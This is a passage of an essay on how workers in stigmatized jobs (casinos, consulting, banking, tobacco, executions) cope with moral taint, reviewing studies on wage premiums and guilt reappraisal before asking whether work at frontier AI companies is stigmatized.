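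Since 2023, more governments have moved in this direction. Since December 2023, Crown's customers in Melbourne have had to set limits before playing its machines. In Britain, a white paper of April 2023 led to a stake limit of £5 a spin on online slot games in April 2025, and £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 the following month. In *An Integrative Review of Transparency for Safer Gambling*, Wang, Bush-Evans and colleagues (2025) also call for independent assessment of companies' voluntary programmes, which would make it harder for a company to count leaflets and training sessions as success.

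Rules that apply to everyone may be easier on staff too. The South Australian employees said they would happily offer information about help to every customer, because nobody would feel singled out and they would not have to judge anyone. A compulsory limit also spares staff that judgement, but it gives them less to be proud of, because customers are unlikely to thank them for a limit that a machine enforces. If such limits work, they could reduce harm without making staff feel any better about their jobs.

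## Do prestige, pay and self-selection protect elite workers?

A casino dealer in Macau who dislikes her job may stay because she couldn't earn as much elsewhere, whereas an investment banker or management consultant usually has other offers. Elite workers also have good degrees, clients who seek their advice and friends in similar jobs. These advantages may protect them from moral taint, but they also make it harder to explain why they chose tainted work.

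### Does prestige protect workers or add to the blame?

According to *Accentuating dirty work* (2022), an interview study of management consultants, high status reduces workers' need to protect themselves from stigma. A corporate lawyer whose firm's name impresses most people can dismiss a critic at a party more easily than a debt collector can. She may also have less need for colleagues to reassure her that her work is respectable. If so, Ashforth and Kreiner's prediction that moral taint draws workers together should hold less well in elite professions than in casinos. The survey of Macau dealers gives this idea some support, since rejecting the occupation was less strongly associated with wanting to quit where the job had higher status.

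Bouwmeester and Kok (2018), in *Moral or Dirty Leadership*, argue that moral taint gets worse the more choice a worker has. They cite Roca's suggestion that people might think worse of a tobacco company's chief executive than of a factory worker there. They also describe the Dutch bank ING's proposal in March 2018 to raise its chief executive's pay by 50%. The public objected so strongly that ING withdrew the proposal, and it lost many customers that month. The ING case is weak evidence about choice, because people may simply have thought the sum too large.

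Someone can be impressed by a banker's career and still blame him more than they would blame a bank clerk, because the clerk had fewer jobs to choose from.

### What bankers and consultants say

Besides blaming other people, some of the retail bankers on the forum that Vaast and Levina studied argued that the 2008 crisis had many causes, or admitted that banking had changed for the worse while implying that it was still basically sound. Bouwmeester and Kok note that the forum study reported no use of social buffers, and suggest that bankers' high status may explain this. But bankers who go to a forum to discuss the crisis with other bankers arguably already have a buffer. The journalist Joris Luyendijk found a "protective bubble" to be common in banking.

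Bouwmeester and Kok interviewed 12 managers at Dutch consultancies and, for each manager, one junior who worked with them. They began each interview with two cartoons and a written joke about consultants. The moral criticism was about how staff were treated. Juniors commonly worked up to 60 hours a week and occasionally 80, although Dutch law limits the average to 48 over 16 weeks. One junior had already burned out.

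All the interviewees said they were proud enough to tell people what they did, although the written joke implied that consultants are ashamed of their job. One manager said he would have put a banker in the joke instead. The interviewees defended the long hours with familiar techniques. A junior recalibrated, saying that people "do great work because of that", and a manager reframed, saying that the juniors were helping others. Juniors used such defences more than managers did.

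The consultants rarely turned to a group for protection. This fits the idea that prestige makes a group less necessary, but juniors could also hardly expect their managers to protect them from criticism of overwork that the managers themselves caused. The researchers themselves classified the long hours as morally dirty, so the study doesn't show how much disapproval the consultants had met outside work.

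Some managers defended the harm but also tried to reduce it. They asked juniors how they were coping, and their firms held talks after every project and gave time off after busy periods. Bouwmeester and Kok think these measures answer moral criticism better than reassurance does, though they warn that firms can also use them to get more work out of people.

In *Accentuating dirty work*, which is based on 24 interviews, Dutch consultants drew attention to the psychological strain of their job instead of playing it down. They described it explicitly, stressed its ambiguity or joked about it. Some wanted to criticize working conditions in the industry, while others wanted to show clients and managers how able and committed they were. The 2018 study also used 24 interviews, so the two may share interviews.

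A consultant who says she worked until three every night last week may be complaining to a friend or advertising herself to a partner in the firm. She can boast about long hours because they are evidence of stamina, which employers value. Boasting should be harder when the work harms other people rather than the worker. A consultant gains little by mentioning how many people lost their jobs on her advice, unless the listener is looking for someone to cut staff.

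### The price of a disliked employer

If a survey finds that an arms company's employees are calm about their work, their colleagues may have taught them to think well of it, as Ashforth and Kreiner would expect. But the company may instead pay them enough to put up with work they dislike, or it may have attracted people who never minded this kind of work.

The idea that disapproval raises pay goes back at least to Adam Smith. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) quotes his 1776 argument that opera singers and dancers earned so much because the public looked down on their work. Smith predicted that their pay would fall if opinion changed, since more people would apply.

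The economist Robert Frank tried to measure this reluctance in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996). He asked Cornell University students to choose between pairs of similar jobs with the same pay. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and the median premium they wanted for switching was $15,000 a year. The students didn't risk losing a real job by naming a high price in a survey, so some might have accepted less from a real employer.

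*The Price of Morals* (Benedict, McClough and McClough, 2006) used a 1998 salary survey and found that business economists earned more in sectors that college students considered low or middling in moral satisfaction than in sectors the students considered high.

Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland. They asked people how immoral various industries were and compared the answers with workers' wages from 2010 to 2016, controlling for age, experience, managerial duties and industry size, among other things. In the 20 industries the researchers chose, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality was associated with 14.8% higher hourly wages. Research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose then chose 50 industries, and the premium fell to between 7.4% and 9.1%, depending on who rated the industries. The lower figures are more trustworthy because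 the researchers could not have picked industries to suit their theory. Even so, tobacco and weapons firms may pay well for reasons the data don't cover.

### Paying people to give harmful advice

Schneider and colleagues created small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory to isolate the effect of immorality. The 240 participants first played a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another player and a donation to treat children with malaria. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied only to their own advantage as having low moral concern.

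Participants then competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. Each stated the lowest wage they would accept for advising a client, who had to choose one of ten options. In some groups, the job was to recommend an option that benefited both the client and the malaria fund. In the others, it was to recommend the only option that cost both of them money, while assuring the client in writing that it would save the most children. The tasks were otherwise the same. After each round, everyone in the group saw who had taken the work, alongside each person's photograph.

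The harmful job paid on average 2.58 Swiss francs more than the neutral job, which paid about 2.90. Participants with low moral concern offered to do the harmful job in 90.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for the others, and they got it 27 percentage points more often. For the neutral job, the two groups behaved almost identically.

People who refused the harmful job in this experiment could hope to prevent some harm by leaving a job unfilled. The researchers removed that reason in a second experiment with 354 participants. The harmful job now involved spreading a false statement about American gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety organization to the National Rifle Association. Each round had four such jobs, and a computer filled any that participants didn't take. Anyone who took one could pay a small sum to reduce the amount moved, so a participant who cared only about the outcome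 had a reason to apply.

Many participants still didn't want the job, even though someone else would do it if they refused. Those with high moral concern avoided it more than the others did, and it still paid a premium of about half a franc, roughly doubling the wage. One person gave up substantial earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the donations.

People who took the harmful job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while people hired for an equivalent beneficial job paid to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. Schneider and colleagues, who had predicted the opposite, suggest that higher wages made generosity easier, or that people who had accepted a bad job wanted to make up for it. The result gives some support to the tobacco recruiter who wanted good citizens in the industry. However, participants with high moral concern took the costly moral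 action more often when they were hired, and they tended to avoid the harmful job.

"Low moral concern" is also a rough label. The share of participants in this group rose from 27.5% in the first experiment to 53.7% in the second, although both drew on students from the same two universities. The stakes changed from malaria treatment to donations in an American political dispute. The game probably measured how much people minded a particular harm as well as how honest they were in general.

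### How selection alone can produce contented staff

The experiments measured wages and choices, and did not ask whether the people who took the harmful job felt at ease. A simple example, based on the model that Schneider and colleagues use, shows why a company's staff might be content even if nobody has comforted them. In the model, a worker accepts a job if

pay − effort − (moral concern × perceived immorality of the job)

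is at least as good as the alternative. The term in brackets is the worker's discomfort, expressed in money.

Suppose 100 engineers could all earn the same salary at an ordinary company. An arms company needs 40 of them for equally demanding work and offers an extra $12,000 a year.

| Number of engineers | Extra pay each would need | Accepts $12,000 extra? | Net gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
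| 20 | $0 | Yes | $12,000 |
| 20 | $10,000 | Yes | $2,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | No | −$8,000 |
| 20 | $40,000 | No | −$28,000 |
| 20 | $80,000 | No | −$68,000 |

On average, the 100 engineers would need $30,000 a year to make up for their discomfort with the work. The 40 who join would need an average of only $5,000, and all of them are better off than at the ordinary company. A researcher who visited the arms company would find calm employees with few regrets, although 80 of the 100 engineers had some objection to the work. The employees would be calm without having changed their minds or learned an ideology from colleagues.

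Half of the new employees receive $12,000 as compensation for a discomfort they don't feel. The company has to pay them the premium because it can't fill its vacancies without the other half. If it grew and needed 60 engineers, it would have to offer more than $20,000, and the average discomfort among its staff would double to $10,000. The staff of a growing company may therefore become less content on average, even if the work stays the same.

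The 20 engineers who need no extra pay may not care about the harm, or they may have good reasons to think the weapons prevent it. We can't tell which from the example, and neither could an employer who looked only at which offers people accepted.

Researchers could test why elite workers seem calm about their jobs by following the same people over time. If self-selection explains the calm, employees should be calm on their first day. If they learn it from colleagues, they should start out uneasy and become calmer. If pay explains it, the more troubled employees should look for other jobs after a pay cut. The job may also change people's behaviour after they join, which experiments on bankers' honesty have tried to test. Without evidence that separates these explanations, calm among highly paid staff, including those at AI companies, doesn't show that taint management works.

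### What executives gain and lose

Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied executives at large American companies from 1992 to 2012. After controlling for company size, performance, managerial ability and corporate governance quality, they found that executives in tobacco, gambling and alcohol earned about $279,000 a year more than others in early-1980s prices, or 24% of average pay. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco, $196,000 in gambling and $186,000 in alcohol.

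Several other results make stigma a plausible cause of the pay premium. Pay rose when executives moved into these industries and fell when they moved out. Tobacco companies paid a larger premium if they were based in states that spent more on preventing smoking. Companies in the three industries paid a smaller premium if they improved their image, for instance through charitable giving.

Chief executives received the largest premium, about $388,000. Novak and Bilinski think this is because the public identifies them with the company, which would fit the claim that people blame those with more choice. But chief executives earn more than their colleagues anyway, so their premium may not be a larger share of their pay.

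High rank did not protect these executives' careers. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and those in tobacco held 35% fewer. Executives who left these companies had 68% lower odds of finding another job within five years than executives elsewhere. The pay premium may therefore have little to do with conscience, since even an executive who sees nothing wrong with cigarettes has good reason to ask for more money if the job will make her harder to employ.

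The pattern may not hold everywhere. A later study, *Are there any negative career consequences for executives*, found no significant difference in executive pay between stigmatized and other industries, and no lasting damage to directors' careers. It calls this a stark contrast with the American results.

### Computer science students look for work

Working for a tobacco company makes an executive's next job harder to get, whereas working for a large technology company makes the next job easier to get for many computer science students. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States for *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, and one said that "just having the name" of such a company makes a résumé much stronger. About two-thirds of the respondents had applied to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft.

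The students ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01. The survey then asked how they felt about issues such as their work serving military purposes or invading people's privacy. If a student was concerned about an issue and had applied to a company involved in it, the survey described the company's conduct and asked for a response. Only 55% of these students said explicitly that they were now less likely to apply.

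About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Others thought that every large company did such things, or that somebody else would take the job if they didn't. Some felt they had no choice, including a student who would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Canadians were especially likely to sound desperate for work. The claim that elite workers deserve more blame because they could work anywhere doesn't apply to a graduate with no offers.

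Abdalla and colleagues sorted the students' explanations of how concerned they were, and the most common category was moral disengagement, at 18% of respondents. They borrowed the term from Bandura and applied it to answers that, for example, minimized the harm or shifted responsibility. One student said of companies that collect data on millions of people, "what's the worst they could do to me?"

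Some students gave answers that could relieve guilt, but the coding can't show that they felt any. The researchers comment that answers like the one about data show a poor understanding of surveillance, but a student who doesn't understand a harm has no need to disengage from it. A student who had studied the question and concluded that the harm was small might have given the same answer. To identify disengagement, researchers would need to know what the students believed before they wanted the job and whether those beliefs changed once they applied.

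The sample was also a small group of volunteers, and students who apply for a job may not take it. Still, the students misjudged one another's views. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, only 1% thought this was the usual view in their field. For companies that damage people's mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. Livermore's scientists made a similar mistake when each told Gusterson that, unlike their colleagues, they thought about ethics. A student who believes nobody else is troubled has little reason to raise her doubts with classmates, who may be keeping quiet because they believe the same thing.

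## Does feeling better about the job weaken moral perception?

Taint management may remove a worker's doubts about the job, whereas a student who only hides her doubts about an employer can still act on them later. Guilt and shame are unpleasant, but people also learn from them that they may be doing something wrong, and a technique that relieves guilt may remove that warning. An engineer who feels guilty about approving a weak safety test has a reason to look at it again, but she may never do so if she has already persuaded herself that the test hardly matters.

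On the rival view, much of the bad feeling in stigmatized jobs is not a sign that the worker is doing anything wrong. An aged care nurse whose friends mock her has done nothing wrong, so nobody loses anything when she stops feeling ashamed. Relief may also protect her from burnout, and an exhausted nurse is unlikely to be careful. Seeing her work more positively could even raise her standards, because once she thinks of washing a resident as "dignity work", she has a new reason to feel bad about doing it roughly.

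Both views can be right, because they concern different feelings. But the same thought can relieve both feelings. Thinking "hardly anyone else would do this job" may help the nurse through an awkward party, and it may also help her forget that she left a resident waiting in a wet bed.

### Five studies of guilt at work

The most direct evidence comes from five studies in *Rethinking reappraisal* (Feinberg, Ford and Flynn, 2020). In psychology, reappraisal means rethinking a situation so that it feels different, for instance by deciding that it isn't a big deal or has unexpected benefits. This covers much of what Ashforth and Kreiner call reframing and recalibrating. Their "refocusing" is closer to distraction, which the studies did not test.

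The first study surveyed 177 full-time employees who had felt guilt and shame at work in the past month. They reported how much they had rethought the situation to feel better (reappraisal), how satisfied and burnt out they were, and how often they misbehaved, for example by mocking a colleague or falsifying a receipt. The table shows the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between reappraisal of each emotion and each outcome.

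| Emotion reappraised | Job satisfaction | Burnout | Misconduct towards colleagues | Misconduct towards the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt and shame | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety | 0.18 | −0.24 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Employees who reappraised guilt and shame more were somewhat more satisfied and less burnt out, but they also behaved worse. Those who reappraised anxiety more had similar benefits without significantly more misconduct. This fits the idea that guilt restrains people in a way that anxiety does not. But the survey can't show whether the reappraisal or the misconduct came first. Misconduct could lead to more reappraisal, since an employee who cheats on her expenses has more guilt to reappraise than an honest one.

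The same survey gives the rival view some support. Burnt-out employees also misbehaved more, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.23 for the two kinds of misconduct. Preventing burnout might therefore remove one cause of misconduct, even while guilt does less to restrain it.

In the second study, 214 employees described how they dealt with guilt and shame at work. A week later, they imagined that a genie would let them do one bad thing at work without anyone finding out. Employees who reappraised more described worse acts, as rated by people who did not know the hypothesis (a correlation of 0.28), and were more willing to carry them out (0.21). They also felt slightly less guilt and shame while imagining the act. Because employees reported their reappraisal a week earlier, the imagined act cannot have caused it, but a long habit of misconduct could have caused both the reappraisal and the responses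 to the genie exercise.

The third study measured real behaviour rather than imagined acts. In pairs, 102 MBA students who also had full-time jobs negotiated for about half an hour while being filmed. Trained observers judged that students who had reported more reappraisal two or three weeks earlier behaved less ethically (0.28). These students had also rated tactics such as lying and false promises as more appropriate (0.39).

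The last two studies were experiments, so they can show causes. In the fourth, 245 university students each made three decisions about how to split $15, each time with a different supposed partner, also a student. Feinberg and colleagues randomly told some of them to rethink the task in a way that reduced their guilt, and told the rest to read the instructions carefully. The students who rethought the task kept $10.01 on average, and the others kept $8.81, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Guilt hardly changed during the task among those who rethought it, but rose from 2.07 to 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 7 among the others.

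Participants told to feel less guilty may also infer that the experimenter expects them to be selfish. Keeping two-thirds of a windfall is less generous than sharing it equally, but many people would not call it wrong.

The fifth study dealt with both problems. Participants recalled something they felt guilty about, and then either reappraised it or practised accepting the feeling without trying to change it. They then did an apparently unrelated word puzzle, with $10 for each of the five fastest people. Participants timed themselves, and the website secretly timed them too. Among those who had reappraised, 52 of 143 (36%) reported a time at least five seconds faster than the real one, compared with 34 of 147 (23%) among those who had accepted their guilt.

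This is better evidence, because the reappraisal concerned a different event and the puzzle involved plain cheating. But nobody did the puzzle without either exercise, so it is still unclear whether reappraisal made people cheat more or acceptance made them cheat less.

### How far does a laboratory task resemble a career?

The misconduct in these studies mostly hurt an employer, a colleague or a stranger in a game. The harm that stigmatizes an industry usually falls on people outside the company, and a cigarette marketer may contribute to it without ever cheating on her expenses. Feinberg and colleagues point out that a company that knowingly pollutes needs staff who can do so without much remorse. For such a company, reappraisal has no drawback, because it makes employees happier and less likely to resist.

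Employers already teach the technique in courses such as "Search Inside Yourself", which began at Google and spread to companies including American Express and Volkswagen (Kinni, 2021, *The Positive Side of Negative Emotions*). A course that helps an employee recover from a failed presentation could also help her recover from misleading a customer.

The experiments also measured guilt and conduct more than perception. People who understated their puzzle times presumably knew they were cheating but felt less bad about it. The MBA students' ratings of lying come closer to showing a change in moral judgement, but the finding is only a correlation, and students who already saw nothing wrong with lying may have found guilt easy to dismiss.

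A career also lasts much longer than an experiment. Over the years, a justification could become automatic with practice, and colleagues who repeat it are probably more persuasive than an instruction on a screen. But a worker also has time to meet the people her work affects, read the critics and change her mind. Researchers would have to follow workers in a stigmatized trade to find out which effect is larger, and the five studies did not do this. They make it plausible that relief from guilt weakens restraint, but give little evidence of how much this matters over twenty years in an arms company.

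### Staff who carry out executions

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, studied people whose job strains the conscience much more. They compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams that comforted the families of the victim and the condemned prisoner, and guards with no part in executions. Michael Osofsky had completed 246 interviews by 2003, according to *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The staff rated their agreement with 19 statements, including one that murderers have lost the right to live.

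The execution teams agreed most with moral, social and economic justifications. They were also the most likely to deny personal responsibility and to see the prisoners as less than human. Support teams rejected these ideas even more firmly than uninvolved guards did, so people's role in an execution seems to matter as well as how close they are to it. The Death Penalty Information Center summarizes the result as disengagement rising with closeness to the execution, but if closeness alone explained it, the uninvolved guards would have rejected these ideas most firmly.

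Prisons divide up the work of an execution in a way that makes responsibility easier to deny. Each member of the team that straps the prisoner down secures one part of the body. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura quotes a guard at San Quentin, in California, who strapped down prisoners' legs at 126 executions and said, "I never pulled the trigger". The business ethicist Susan Ravenscroft told La Nación that employees of arms and tobacco companies do much the same when they say they only keep the books.

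One member of an execution team said that his first execution had disturbed him but the next two or three had not, and he found this the hardest part: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He still believed that he should be disturbed, so his moral perception had outlasted his distress, though someone who had lost both would have had nothing to report.

Other workers also found only partial relief. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* describes Osofsky's earlier interviews with 50 people who worked with condemned prisoners at Louisiana's Angola prison. Many felt guilty and looked for redemption in their religion, and about a quarter opposed the death penalty. One officer never slept on the night after an execution and wondered how society would judge him and his colleagues in 500 years.

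Like the research on tobacco documents and student job-seekers, the questionnaire could not distinguish an excuse from a conviction. A guard who sincerely believed that executions save lives would score as morally disengaged, even though his conscience might be fully engaged. This defense is harder to make for the belief that prisoners have lost their human qualities.

### Which came first, the job or the justification?

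Cross-sectional surveys, which compare people at a single time, cannot show the order of events. The execution teams may have learned their justifications on the job. Most of the staff at Angola chose to work on death row, so the teams may instead have joined because they already held those beliefs. Or a third influence, such as a strict religious upbringing in a prison town, may have led people to both the beliefs and the work. The questionnaire answers would be the same in each case.

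Staff turnover makes it even harder to tell whether the job changes people's moral views. Bandura reports that support staff moved from moral engagement to disengagement as they took part in more executions. But a comparison of new and experienced staff would show the same pattern if nobody changed and the most troubled members transferred out. Bandura attributes the shift to support staff hearing victims' families describe how their relatives died. If so, some of the change may be a response to new information about what the prisoner did, which bears on what he deserves.

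Justifications may also come both before and after the act. Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, argue that people use them first to make an unethical act easier, and again to cope with guilt and shame when they learn its consequences. *Two Dimensions of Moral Cognition as Correlates of Different Forms of Participation*, an article on bullying, describes a sequence in which children learn to excuse their behavior afterwards and later start to excuse it beforehand. Similarly, a guard could join without strong views, justify his first execution afterwards, and volunteer for the second because he had justified the first.

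As with elite workers, researchers could follow recruits over time, including those who left, to establish whether relief comes before any loss of moral perception. They would need to ask recruits about specific facts as well as how comfortable they felt. If recruits became calmer but noticed a botched procedure just as quickly as before, feeling better would have done little to weaken their moral perception.

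### The bankers and the coin tosses

An experiment can avoid part of this problem by choosing at random who thinks about the job. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal did this with bank employees (about 200, according to the University of Zurich) in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). Maréchal told Scientific American (*Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*) that the key question was whether the business culture makes bankers dishonest or whether dishonest people choose banking.

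The bankers tossed coins for money and reported their own results. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but too many winning tosses across a group would reveal dishonesty. Bankers were honest on average when the researchers had not reminded them of their job, but a significant share cheated after thinking about their work. Employees in other industries did not become more dishonest when they thought about their own jobs. The result counts against the idea that banking simply attracts dishonest people, because bankers from the same bank behaved honestly when they were thinking about something else.

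A larger study did not find the effect. In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo gave the same task to 1,282 people, including 768 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Some of the bankers cheated, but reminding them of their job did not significantly increase cheating.

The replication has its own selection problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks. Only two agreed to take part, both commercial banks. Rahwan and colleagues expected that only banks with a sound culture had accepted. The original result may therefore be a fluke, or it may hold only at some banks.

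Even a firm result would not show whether feeling better about the job weakens moral perception, because neither experiment changed how bankers justified their work or how guilty they felt about it. A banker might cheat after thinking about her job because she has learned to excuse cheating, or because she thinks people expect it of bankers.

### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Even if researchers showed that a job leads people to adopt comforting beliefs, this would explain why they hold the beliefs without showing that the beliefs are false. The sleepless officer at Angola said he had to believe executions deter crime, although he admitted that the facts suggested otherwise. His need explains his belief, but he would need it just as much if it were true. Whether executions deter anyone depends on what potential murderers do.

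An explanation can still reduce how much weight outsiders should give to the person's opinion. Suppose that 90% of a company's staff would call its product safe if it were safe, and 80% would do so if it were not. An outsider who thinks the two possibilities equally likely then hears one randomly chosen employee call it safe. The outsider should raise the probability of safety only from 50% to about 53%, because

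0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The employee's opinion turned out to be nearly worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make the product more dangerous. If she also produces test results, outsiders can check them without trusting her.

The same reasoning applies to critics. A campaigner may have joined a movement because her friends were in it, and a competitor may exaggerate a danger to win customers. Such motives, like an employee's salary, are a reason to check a person's claims, but they don't prove the claims false, since people on both sides of most disputes have them.

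### Signs that a justification depends on reasons

An outsider who can't judge the facts directly can still look at how a worker treats her justification. Three signs, each of which can mislead, suggest that she is responding to reasons and not only looking for comfort: she can say what would undermine the justification, she changes it when the facts change, and she acts on it even when doing so is against her interests.

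A weapons engineer might say that she would resign if her company sold missiles to a government that was attacking its neighbours. This statement is useful because other people can check whether such a sale has happened. One member of an execution team said, "I'd stop if I felt it were against my morals and the bible." Whether that condition is met depends on a feeling, and reappraisal can stop the feeling from arising. People can also choose conditions that will almost certainly never be met, or decide when the time comes that events do not quite qualify. Some good justifications rest on a principle that no single fact would overturn. A defence lawyer who thinks everyone deserves a defence can say which argument would change her mind, but perhaps not which event.

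Responding to evidence is harder to fake, but observers can easily mistake other changes for it. Philip Morris, for instance, stopped disputing the harm of smoking more because of lawsuits and public pressure than because of new evidence, and it kept defending and selling cigarettes. When someone's arguments keep changing but always support the same conclusion, the conclusion probably does not depend on them. A worker who responds to evidence should become less confident, or want to change part of the work, when the evidence goes against her. Keeping the same view is not a fault if nothing relevant has happened. An arms worker who talked about defending Sweden's borders before Russia invaded Ukraine did not need a new argument afterwards.

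Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that the belief affects more than what a person says. Roy Woodruff gave up his position at Livermore in the dispute over what the government should hear about the X-ray laser. In the Zurich labour-market experiments, one participant left the session and lost the earnings, although leaving could not change the donations. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong, like the Colombian paramilitaries who risked their lives to "protect" civilians. A company can also spend money on a gesture because it expects to gain more from looking sincere. An individual's sacrifice may strengthen the belief that led to it, since an engineer who took a pay cut to join a company has an extra reason not to conclude that joining was a mistake.

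The lack of a sacrifice can also mislead. An embalmer whose work harms nobody has nothing to give up, and a worker with debts may stay in a job she has concluded is wrong. Someone who shows all three signs can still be mistaken. A bomb designer could name the treaty that would make him stop, lose confidence in deterrence after a near-accident, and give up a promotion to correct a misleading report, and still be wrong about whether his bombs make a war less likely.

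## Is work at frontier AI companies morally stigmatized?

The theory of dirty work applies to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, only if enough outsiders disapprove of the jobs there, which isn't quite the same as disliking the technology. If outsiders admire the people who train AI models, or never think about them, an AI engineer has no taint to manage, even if she defends her work with the same arguments as a bomb designer.

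### What Americans think of AI

In five recent surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways, negative answers outnumbered positive ones (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In another poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports a third poll with a similar result.

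Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports less hostile opinion. In early October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that change may be sampling error, but it may also mean many people's opinions aren't very firm.

These polls measured opinions of AI, not of the people who build it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still be proud of a niece who works at OpenAI. Nobody seems to have surveyed how friends and strangers treat AI staff, or asked the public to rate AI developers for moral taint, as the Italian students rated bankers and debt collectors.

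### Critics who know the staff

The harshest disapproval comes from people who think AI could kill everyone. In an online debate in 2025, one writer urged others to shame and ostracize the people building advanced AI, and to call them evil, until they quit and exposed their former employers. Another participant disliked this rhetoric but thought that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history.

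Such demands also suggest that the stigma was weak at the time, since people would have little need to call for a stigma that already existed. The first writer complained that people who feared AI still treated its builders as members of their own group, because the builders were often their friends, housemates or old classmates. A supporter who had protested outside AI companies asked for a guide to taking a firm moral stand without losing such friends.

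The criticism has since become more prominent. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved, and told staff who put safety first that it was time to leave. But he said he was not judging those who stayed, who had information and resources that outsiders lack. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, was short of such staff and could use those who took his advice.

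*The MisAnthropic Statement* is harsher. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nobel laureates and the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton.

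Some of the signatories clearly don't think building AI is wrong in itself. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, also signed. They all accused one company, Anthropic, of hypocrisy and power-seeking, and a signatory could work for a competitor that promised less without being inconsistent.

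Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Fortune that it wanted AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to its vision (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In September, after a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company had cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

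On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on self-improving AI. The crowd was small compared with the anti-nuclear protests at Livermore, but the critics may matter to the staff out of proportion to their numbers. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that some prominent members of that community now regard the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An AI researcher may mind an old colleague's contempt more than public disapproval in a poll, much as correctional officers minded the contempt of the police.

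### Pay, applicants and a record share sale

Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale is useful evidence about stigma transfer, because the fear of being associated with Anthropic evidently did not keep investors away. It is poor evidence that the public approves of Anthropic, because profitable companies can be widely despised, as Philip Morris was in the 1990s.

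More than a billion people use AI, but this is weaker evidence against stigma than it seems, because people can use a product without approving of it. In Navigator Research's poll, more Americans used AI every week than viewed it favourably. Similarly, most of Philip Morris's customers wanted to quit smoking.

High pay is ambiguous evidence too. Some AI developers earn millions of dollars a year. This could be a sign of stigma, because employers that people consider immoral tend to pay more, or it could just reflect how few people have the skills.

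The demand for jobs at AI companies is harder to reconcile with a strong stigma. They can choose from a great many applicants, while Philip Morris's executives had to court candidates at small dinners. A tobacco company's name can also hurt a résumé, but a big technology company's name helps.

Even critics of the AI companies hire people who used to work there. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says he was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. A former Anthropic researcher spoke at the November protest. Moral stigma usually stays with people after they leave a job, but here it seems to fade quickly, at least for those who leave with a public warning.

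Work at frontier AI companies therefore seems to be strongly morally stigmatized within a small community, but only weakly, if at all, among the wider public. The small community includes many of the staff's friends and former colleagues, so some employees have taint to manage, though others may never meet anyone who thinks badly of their job.

### Core stigma or event stigma?

People object to AI companies for different reasons, and the stigma differs with the objection.

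| Objection | What might satisfy the critic | Kind of stigma |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses people could kill everyone | Giving up the attempt to build it | Core |
| AI takes people's jobs | Selling tools that help workers without replacing them | Mostly core, since doing people's work is much of what the companies sell |
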